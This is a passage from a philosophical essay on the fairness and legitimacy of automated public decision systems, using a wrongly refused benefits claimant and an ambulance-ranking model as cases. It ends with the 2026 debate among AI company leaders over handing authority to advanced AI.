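Rüger argues that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thicker glass. A bystander has to choose whether the villain shoots at the weak box, which would kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants would survive with a permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds would save her.

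Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, Rüger puts life with the disfigurement at 9.5. If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each can expect (10 + 25 × 9.5)/26, or about 9.52. On the ex ante view, the bystander should therefore let the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should have that effect.

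The benefits system is rather like the opaque boxes. A false match depends on existing records, so the claimant's name and file may have made the error in her case almost certain before the agency switched the model on. If the agency had tested the model on its existing files and checked the refusals, it could have identified some of the people the model would wrongly refuse. Because it didn't check, it could go on saying that everyone faced a 3% risk.

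Frick has a partial reply. He excuses decision-makers from finding out who will lose only when doing so would cost more than anyone could fairly expect them to spend, so an agency that skipped a cheap trial would have no excuse. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what anyone knows, so that an agency could not improve its case by staying ignorant. But if the records have already settled whether a false match will happen, it is hard to say what its objective risk is.

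### When one group's risk rises

The ex ante defence fails more plainly if the system makes some people's prospects worse. In the earlier example, the risk rose from 5% to 12% for 10,000 people with common names and fell to 2% for everyone else. Each person with a common name can complain that the system raised their risk by seven percentage points. If the agency kept its caseworkers, each of the others could complain only that their risk was three points higher than it would be under the system. Contractualists compare these complaints one at a time, so the complaint of a person with a common name prevails even though the other group is nine times as large.

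This protection is uneven. If the risk for people with common names rose only to 7%, their complaint would be worth two points and everyone else's would be worth three, so the agency could make the minority worse off to benefit the majority. But if only ten claimants had common names and their risk rose to 12%, they could block a system that would spare about 3,000 other people a wrong denial.

Frick accepts that his view can go too far in this way. He describes a miner, Jones, who will die underground unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick's theory favours Jones, because his complaint is stronger than any other single miner's. With 1,000 other miners, however, about 20 more would be expected to die if the money went to Jones, and Frick thinks a contractualist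 should also consider this greater loss of life. Rüger points out that ex post contractualists can make the same exception, and doubts that much is left of the theory if it needs an exception whenever its conclusions seem wrong. He has a point, but the exception may only show that people care about both individual complaints and how many people die.

### Whether the missing answer is a separate complaint

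In these comparisons, the missing answer has counted as something that makes a wrong denial worse. This is largely true for the benefit claimant, because an answer in the first week would have prevented most of the damage.

Another woman, whose claim the agency correctly refuses without telling her why, may also have a complaint. She has none if a missing answer matters only because it adds to a wrong denial. But she cannot know that the refusal is correct, and she has the same interest as the claimant in understanding the rules that govern her income. If she does have a complaint, the total must also include the loss to people who are correctly refused without an answer. Suppose caseworkers and the system would both correctly refuse another 20,000 people. When the system answers nobody, 23,000 people lack an answer instead of 3,000. If each of them loses *a*, the system is better in total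 only when *a* is below about 0.09. The loss is probably smaller for someone who was never entitled to the money, but there are many more such people.

Scanlon's theory also lets people object to a principle because of what it implies about their status, as Endörfer notes. Endörfer reports Rahul Kumar's distinction between objecting to the effects of conduct and objecting to what it means to permit it. Even if reasons would not have changed the result, the woman could object that a rule allowing officials to stop people's income without giving reasons treats her as someone to whom they need not justify themselves.

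The claimant seems to have both complaints. If the computer had corrected its mistake overnight and restored her payments before she missed any rent, the damage would have disappeared. She could still ask why the payments had stopped, although few people would think the agency had to put other work aside to tell her.

### An answer owed out of respect

Stephen Darwall's work helps explain why a claimant might be owed an answer regardless of its effects. Darwall distinguishes appraisal respect, which people earn by their character or achievements, from recognition respect, which they are owed simply as persons. An official may think the claimant is hopeless with money, but he still has to treat her as someone who can make demands of him. In Darwall's example, a man standing on someone's foot cannot make up for it by stepping off two other people's feet.

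If the agency owes the claimant an answer, then, it cannot meet that obligation by answering two other people. The obligation is not absolute, though, and an official might be right to keep her waiting while he arranged an emergency payment for a family without food. He would still owe her the call afterwards, so the justified delay would leave a moral remainder.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that ethics doesn't consist of satisfying as many preferences as possible, because that would permit feeding a few Christians to lions if enough Roman spectators enjoyed it. He thinks people also have reason to care about how someone reaches a decision. A patient with suspected cancer may want only the most accurate diagnosis, whether from a doctor or a machine. A defendant has more reason to mind if a machine sentences her to prison, even if it is less biased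 than a judge. Citizens who judge one another stand in a reciprocal relationship, since the judge lives under the same law and has to answer for the sentence, while a machine does neither.

A benefits decision falls between the two. Like a diagnosis, it often has a correct answer, and the claimant mainly wants the agency to find it. But the agency is also using public power over her, and an accusation that she has hidden earnings is closer to a verdict than to a test result.

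Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a machine's decision can be correct and still lack something. When a court sends someone to prison or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, she thinks a human being should endorse the decision for that particular person, aware of what it will do to their life. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and holds that recognition respect requires it. Someone who merely reports a machine's conclusion does not bear the weight. She adds that people who hand over such decisions lose something too, because they stop exercising their moral judgement and feeling responsible for their society.

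This explains why it was wrong for the operator to read out the result, which would have been a poor way to treat the claimant even if she had been ineligible. But Susienka's standard is very demanding for a mass benefits system. A caseworker who decides eighty files a day may not bear much weight for any of them. Susienka also goes too far in saying that we learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A doctor who knows that a treatment works for 90% of similar patients knows something useful about the next one, as long as he also looks for what makes her different.

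### A right to a human decision

Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, propose a human right to a human decision. It would cover decisions that significantly affect people's rights, duties or basic interests, such as those about hiring, prison sentences, loans and welfare benefits. The right would forbid the use of AI for some of these decisions, and for others it would let people either opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards. In the Schmidt Sciences interview *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas describes it as mainly a right to have a human make the decision, not a right of appeal. He compares it to trial by jury, which people value even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts.

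Ober and Tasioulas give three reasons for the right. First, people want an explanation that gives the real grounds for a decision. The system Lex Machina, for example, can predict the results of patent cases from facts such as the judge's name, which would not justify a ruling. Second, people want a decision-maker who can be accountable. Ober and Tasioulas accept that the officials who introduced an AI judge would be accountable for doing so, but think this is too remote from the individual case. Third, a human judge shares the defendant's vulnerability, so a merciful sentence from a human judge can express fellow feeling that the same sentence from a machine cannot.

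Only the argument from fellow feeling clearly requires a human to make the original decision. A named official could review the claimant's file after the model refused her, give reasons that he accepted as his own, and restart her payments. She would then have an explanation and someone accountable for her case. An agency could also have humans make every decision and never explain any of them. For someone who wants an answer, a right of appeal to an official with time and authority may therefore matter more than a guarantee that a human decided first.

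Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that there is a general right to one, although Susienka lists him among its supporters. Huq considers the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got help only when a conscientious official looked into the result. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but warns against designing a whole system around it, because human reviewers also make mistakes. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more discretion over sentences in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. Studies of probation officers found that their predictions became less accurate when they overrode a risk score.

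Huq also doesn't think a human decision is always more respectful. An official may be rushed or prejudiced, and some benefit claimants might find a machine less humiliating to deal with. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet industry standards and comply with due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* supports a similar approach with the example of wealthy parents who appeal against their children's correct low grades. If reviewers wrongly raise enough of these grades, appeals will increase the total number of errors.

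Appeals can increase the total number of errors, but that total doesn't show who bears them or how heavily. Suppose all 23,000 people whom the benefits system refuses can appeal. Reviewers reverse 60% of the 3,000 wrong refusals and 10% of the 20,000 correct ones. They correct 1,800 mistakes and make 2,000 new ones, so the system becomes less accurate. But the corrections give 1,800 people back the money they live on, while the cost of the new mistakes is spread among millions of taxpayers. A contractualist would have good reason to keep the appeals. The argument would be different if one applicant's success took a hospital bed or a university place from another.

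A well-calibrated system would have protected many claimants from false matches, and audits might have done more for them than individual reviews. But even a very accurate system will harm some people, and someone who learns that it met every standard still does not know why it refused her. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* defends Huq's preference for improving machines unless their errors are harder to remedy than human ones. The machine's errors were harder to remedy at the claimant's agency, because nobody she could reach had the power to correct them.

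### Trading an answer for accuracy

Human institutions often leave people without answers too, which is a fair objection to comparing real machines with ideal caseworkers. It does not show that institutions owe nobody an answer, because two agencies that both ignore their claimants may both be wronging them. Solove and Matsumi (2024) also deny that flaws in human decisions justify automating them, arguing that automation changes the decision itself by favouring whatever is easy to measure. For instance, the model in the claimant's case could compare earnings but could not take into account that she had been too ill to work that year.

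A strict ban on machine decisions would have terrible results in some settings. A car's emergency brake has to act before any human could decide, and if a diagnostic system finds cancers that doctors miss, banning it would kill people. Ober and Tasioulas therefore describe the right they propose as qualified and leave its exact limits to public debate. A right to an answer afterwards would do less of this harm. An engineer can explain to an injured passenger why the brake works as it does, even though nobody could have consulted the passenger at the time.

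Some people would give up a human decision for a more accurate one. Susienka accepts that someone who has repeatedly met prejudice in court might prefer an AI judge, and does not want to deny her one. But choosing a machine's decision does not mean giving up the claim to an answer. A patient who picks the surgeon with the lowest death rate still expects the hospital to talk to her if the operation goes wrong. A person might also agree to give up the answer for a large enough gain in accuracy, but she would need to know what she was giving up and have a real alternative. The claimant had neither, since only one agency pays her benefit and it did not ask her.

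### Adding up comparable losses

Many philosophers want to protect individuals without ignoring numbers. Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have developed different forms of a view called limited aggregation, which allows people's losses to be added up only if each is serious enough to compare with the gravest loss at stake. On this view, preventing headaches, however many, cannot outweigh saving one life, but saving many people from losing their legs might.

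In the earlier case, caseworkers answer 60% of the people they wrongly refuse and the system answers 10%. Suppose a wrong denial is a loss of 1 unit for someone who gets an answer and 3 units for someone who does not. The system then leaves 700 more people with a loss of 3 than the caseworkers do, and 2,700 fewer with a loss of 1, so the total loss is 600 units lower with the system. Under limited aggregation, the system is still better if the smaller loss is serious enough to count against the larger one. If it is not, the agency should consider only the 700 and keep its caseworkers.

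A week without income can mean missed meals, so it is probably serious enough to count, even against an eviction. But it is hard to say where the limit lies. A million people whose loss is just serious enough can outweigh almost anything, yet they would count for nothing if the loss were slightly milder. Such a sharp change is difficult to defend, though the alternatives are to let enough headaches outweigh a death or to let numbers count only to break a tie.

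The view is more useful when the agency says that it cannot afford to answer people. Suppose employing enough officials would cost €3 million a year, or 30 cents for each of 10 million taxpayers. Losing 30 cents is not comparable to losing a home, so under limited aggregation the taxpayers' savings could not justify leaving the claimant without an answer. But if the agency would otherwise spend the €3 million on home care for disabled people, their losses could be as serious as hers, and the agency would have to count those losses.

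## Whether a decision system can be legitimate when its harm cannot be repaired

Somebody has to decide whether the €3 million goes to home care or to officials who can answer claimants. The contractor that built the benefits model might choose more wisely than parliament, but it lacks legitimacy, which is the right to make decisions that bind other people.

### Deciding well and having the right to decide

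Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of someone who invests well and has a friend who spends impulsively. He would manage her money better than she does, but that does not entitle him to take over her bank account. A use of power can be justified even when the people who hold that power have no right to it. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but preventing murder was a good enough reason for it to enforce the law against murder.

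A decision can also be legitimate without being justified. If parliament debated the benefits model openly and voted to keep the caseworkers, it might be making a mistake that would make thousands of people lose their payments, but the decision would still be parliament's to make. Robodebt was neither justified nor legitimate, because it harmed people and had no basis in law.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates what power is for, how people exercise it and who exercises it. Good results only show that power serves a good purpose. If the wrong people hold it, or use it in the wrong way, good enough results may outweigh the objection but still leave what he calls a moral residue. Lazar reserves "legitimacy" for how people use power and calls the right to hold it "authority", though he notes in his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City*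 (2024) that most political philosophers call that right legitimacy.

Stone and Mittelstadt warn that people stop questioning an institution once they deal with it every day, and that automated systems can seem objective when they are not. Experiments on whether people find a procedure fair can therefore show that people accept an agency's power, but not that the agency is entitled to it.

A benefits agency normally gets its power from a statute, and Stone and Mittelstadt do not think it needs new permission just because it automates its decisions. But automation can pass some of that power to someone else. An engineer at the contractor decided that a shared name was enough to match two files. That was in effect a rule about who gets money, and no legislature had authorised the engineer to make it.

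### Following someone who judges better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how good judgement can confer authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he proposed that one person normally has authority over another if the second person would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by weighing those reasons herself. For example, a patient who takes several medicines will probably avoid dangerous combinations more reliably by obeying her pharmacist than by studying chemistry. Raz called this the service conception because he thought authority exists to serve the people under it.

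A more accurate benefits model may pass this test for the official who uses it to decide whether to pay a claimant. He has a reason to pay everyone who qualifies, and he may do that better by following the model. This gives the model some authority over him, but it is less clear that it gives the agency authority over the claimant, because the model's output is not an instruction to her. Raz also thought that authority could vary from person to person. If the model wrongly denies 12% of people with common names and caseworkers wrongly deny 5%, an official who defers to the model about everyone else should not defer to it about them.

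Raz accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. He also distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. A long sum may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they add it up again, but if exactly one of the numbers contains a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong. The false match is a clear mistake because the claimant could recognise it without knowing how the model worked. Raz left open whether a clearly mistaken directive is still binding. Either way, an agency that let claimants report clear mistakes would act better on its reasons than one that did not, so even a test of good judgement supports giving the claimant someone to contact.

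### Reasons the public can inspect

Lazar argues that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, and that competence alone is not enough. He says people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. He also argues that people must be able to find out whether those who govern them have been authorised. In his example, a town secretly appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. A stranger then orders someone to pick up rubbish and cannot prove that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the stranger any authority.

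Lazar concludes that public bodies must be able to explain their decision systems to a reasonably competent citizen. They should be able to show which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses and who authorised it, but they do not have to explain every weight in a model. They owe this mainly to the political community, so an agency could sometimes meet the duty by explaining its system to members of parliament, which would help the public more than the claimant. He even thinks that a person often has no valid complaint about a decision that was right on its merits, although everyone else may object to how officials reached it. The claimant still has a valid complaint because the decision about her was wrong, but a woman whom the agency correctly refused without giving reasons might not.

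Some philosophers would require an automated system to be justified by reasons that no reasonable person could reject. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such reasons could settle the system's details. For instance, reasonable people disagree about how many wrong denials an agency should accept to catch one more fraud. Stone and Mittelstadt prefer to give citizens equal influence over such choices through democratic procedures.

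In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher warns that algorithms could undermine legitimate decision procedures. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If knowledge gave people the right to rule, experts could claim power over everyone else, and an algorithm that outperformed the experts could replace them. Danaher objects that a legitimate procedure must also let people take part in it and understand it. Society could resist algorithms by keeping them out of public decisions, or accommodate them by helping people follow what they do, but he doubts that either would work without endangering other things people value.

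*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of people's rights or of duties owed to them. This fits the claimant, who would hardly care that nobody could read the model's weights if someone had corrected her file on the first day. The paper also suggests that algorithmic decision-makers may not have such duties, so ordinary standards of legitimacy may not apply to them. But the agency has those duties whatever software it uses.

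### A chance to be heard

Lawyers have traditionally judged public power by its procedures. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron explained that American agencies must give people notice and a chance to be heard, and must normally let the public comment on new rules. Automation can weaken both protections. Programmers alter rules when they turn them into code, so the rules change without public comment, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right.

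US courts already decide when someone gets a hearing, and how full it must be, partly by whether a later payment could make up for a mistake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while she waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. Those benefits did not depend on financial need, and a successful claimant would receive the missed payments. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family of the claimant, George Eldridge, had lost their home to foreclosure after his benefits stopped.

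*Mathews* also requires courts to weigh the value of extra safeguards against their cost. Citron argued that this works badly for software. Suppose it costs €100,000 to find out how a program reaches its results, and doing so would win one claimant €2,000. The cost looks excessive for her case alone, but if the same fault has cost 300 people €2,000 each, finding it is worth €600,000.

Reversing mistakes is only one purpose of a procedure. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, considers the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's proposal to let AI replace judges if its written judgments persuade a panel of expert lawyers as well as those of human judges do. Volokh thinks only the result matters. Tasioulas accepts that human judges can be alarmingly inconsistent. One American asylum judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the system assigned cases at random. But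 he distinguishes decisions that match the law from decisions that a judge reaches because of the law. An image classifier, for example, told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture, so it was often right for a bad reason.

Tasioulas thinks the rule of law respects people's ability to guide their lives by reasons, and that this requires judges to do more than reach correct results. As in his other work, he wants a judge who gives the real reasons for a decision, takes responsibility for that particular case, and lives under the same law as the people in court.

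A future AI might meet the requirement about reasons by applying the law and describing its reasoning faithfully. Tasioulas would still deny that it had committed itself to the law or could answer for its judgment, though he allows that better results may sometimes outweigh these losses. He is writing about appeal judges, and his argument is weaker for a routine benefits decision that a caseworker would have made in four minutes.

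### Two systems with equal benefits

These tests give the same result for many ordinary systems, but different results when mistakes cannot be repaired. Suppose that the benefits model prevents 2,000 wrong denials a year, and that an ambulance service uses another model to rank emergency calls. When human call handlers ranked the calls, 50 people a year died because they were wrongly given low priority. The model has reduced that number to 30. Assume that the two systems produce equal gains in welfare and that a statute authorises both.

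| Test | Benefit errors that an appeal reverses | Fatal ambulance errors that an inquiry traces | Fatal ambulance errors that nobody traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgement (Raz) | Passes if the model is better for claimants of each kind | Passes if trials show fewer deaths | Passes if trials show fewer deaths |
| Public justification (Lazar) | Passes if the rules and their authors are public | Passes if the service also defends the risk publicly | Doubtful, because the public cannot see what goes wrong |
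| Procedure (Citron, Tasioulas) | Passes if the appeal comes in time | No remedy for the dead, though their families can get a hearing | Fails, because nobody knows to ask for a hearing |

Whether harm can be repaired matters least under Raz's test. A death counts heavily in a comparison of the model with human call handlers, but it gets no extra weight for being irreversible. A trial could show that districts using the model had fewer deaths, even if no family ever learned that the model had caused a relative's death.

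Whether harm can be repaired matters most for procedure. An appeal is useless to a caller who has died, so the service has to protect her earlier. It could consult the public on the ranking rules, let call handlers raise a caller's priority, and send an ambulance whenever the model is unsure. After a death it could still hold an inquiry, which would give the family an explanation and perhaps protect the next caller. The same reasoning applies to benefits if the appeal takes too long. A successful appeal in the eleventh week could recover the claimant's arrears, but not a home she had already lost.

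A decision system can be legitimate even if its mistakes kill people. Somebody has to rank the calls, and if fatal mistakes ruled out legitimacy, the human call handlers would have had no right to rank them either, because their mistakes killed more people.

Undetected errors are a more serious threat to legitimacy than irreparable ones, because nobody can contest them, learn from them or hold anyone to account for them. But services can often find more errors than they do. If the ambulance service checked a random 5% of its calls, it would expect to find one or two of the 30 fatal mistakes. Suppose 600 people a year die soon after the model gives them low priority. Doctors who reviewed all of those deaths would have a chance of finding every mistake. A service that could afford this review but chose not to do it would have a much weaker claim to legitimacy than one whose errors could not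 be traced.

### What can stand in for repair

If a harm cannot be repaired, an institution may try to justify the risk beforehand, most obviously by obtaining consent. A patient who understands the risks of an operation and chooses it has less reason to complain if it goes wrong. But consent has to be informed and voluntary, and someone calling an ambulance has no time to read about a ranking model and no other service to call. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people have fewer alternatives, so consent is a weaker justification for the people who rely most on these systems.

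A fair distribution of risk can do more than a fall in total deaths to make a system legitimate when its harm cannot be repaired. On the ex ante view, which judges a system by the risks each person faces beforehand, every caller has reason to accept a model for ranking emergency calls if it makes her safer. But if the model often misunderstands people with strong accents and ranks their calls too low, they still have a complaint even though fewer people die overall.

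Public authorisation settles who may impose the risk, provided the public knows what the risk is and can withdraw its permission. A company cannot give itself this authorisation. Lazar makes this point in a lecture, using the example of the board Facebook created to review its content decisions. The board's authority came only from Facebook.

A standing compensation fund spreads the financial cost of a death, but it does nothing for the person who died and cannot pay relatives who never learn they have a claim.

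Vaccination programmes combine all four, which helps explain why most people accept them even though a vaccine very occasionally kills or disables someone. Parents usually give consent, and where vaccination is compulsory, a legislature has normally made that decision. Nearly every child faces a similar small risk and gains protection from both her own dose and other people's. Many countries also have a fund to compensate those who are injured.

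Health authorities also monitor vaccines for harm after approving them. In 1999 the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, from the American market after reports linked it to a rare blockage of the bowel. The extra risk was roughly one case in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Doctors could not always tell whether the vaccine had caused a particular child's blockage, but the authorities detected the overall pattern and acted on it within about a year of approval.

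Lazar similarly explains why patients may reasonably accept a treatment that nobody fully understands. Researchers can test it in trials, and patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. He notes that these conditions are often missing when institutions use algorithms to exercise power. Trials cannot show, for instance, whether a particular defendant would have reoffended if a judge had released him.

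Vaccine injuries also differ from wrong decisions because no official chooses which child will be injured. A family can ask why the authorities recommended the vaccine, and one public answer may serve for everyone. When the ambulance model ranks a woman below another caller, her family can also ask why it ranked *her* so low. Consent, fair risks, authorisation and a fund might together give the service the right to use the model, but the service would still need someone who could explain her ranking.

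### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about a much larger transfer of power. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once cars drive more safely than people, people should drive much less, if at all. Similarly, they argue that if AI can prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to give it control may be irrational or even unethical.

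Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. This resembles Raz's exception for matters that people should decide for themselves.

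Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from start to finish. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), lists driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as his examples of such tasks. Amodei added that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

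Amodei's principle about legitimacy agrees with Lazar's, and it rules out the argument that AI should govern because it would govern better. Governing is harder to distinguish from completing a task. Scoring the claimant's file is a task that a computer can do entirely, but it is also an exercise of public power, because the score determines whether she gets the money she lives on. Writing software is also a task, but whoever writes software that determines who qualifies for benefits helps make the rules. An AI could do a great deal of governing through tasks like these without anyone appointing it to govern.

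People also can't use the phrase "life-critical" to identify where they should hand over control. A car's emergency brake and the ambulance model can both save lives, but the ambulance model also determines who gets help first.

A better line depends on whether the system decides what someone may do or receive, and whether that person can refuse its decision. A cancer drug designed by an AI still needs a regulator's approval and a patient's agreement, so people who can answer for the drug review it before the patient takes it. For an emergency brake, the manufacturer usually needs to answer only for the design, because nobody could review each use in time. For decisions about benefits, prison or ambulance priority, someone must answer for the rules, be able to explain how they applied to a particular person, and have the power to change the result wherever there is time. Under this standard,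 AI could do most of the work on a benefits claim, but the agency could not leave the claimant with an operator who can only read out the score.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that Amodei starts too late. A legitimate process, on Lovely's view, would begin by asking the public whether companies should build such systems at all, and Lovely doubts that voters would agree. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats later consultation as full authorisation. But democracies do not normally vote on an invention before anyone develops it, and a legislature can still regulate or forbid it. Lovely's point is stronger if the technology might soon be too powerful for a legislature to control.

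According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that many people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the direction of society. He thinks they share it because the change seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Predicting the change does not give anyone the right to bring it about.

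Handing authority to an AI could also be irreparable in a way that a single wrong decision is not. If voters lost confidence in the ambulance model, they could take away its authority and the service could train call handlers again. But Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If an AI had governed for that long, voters might still have the right to remove it but have nobody who knew how to do its work.
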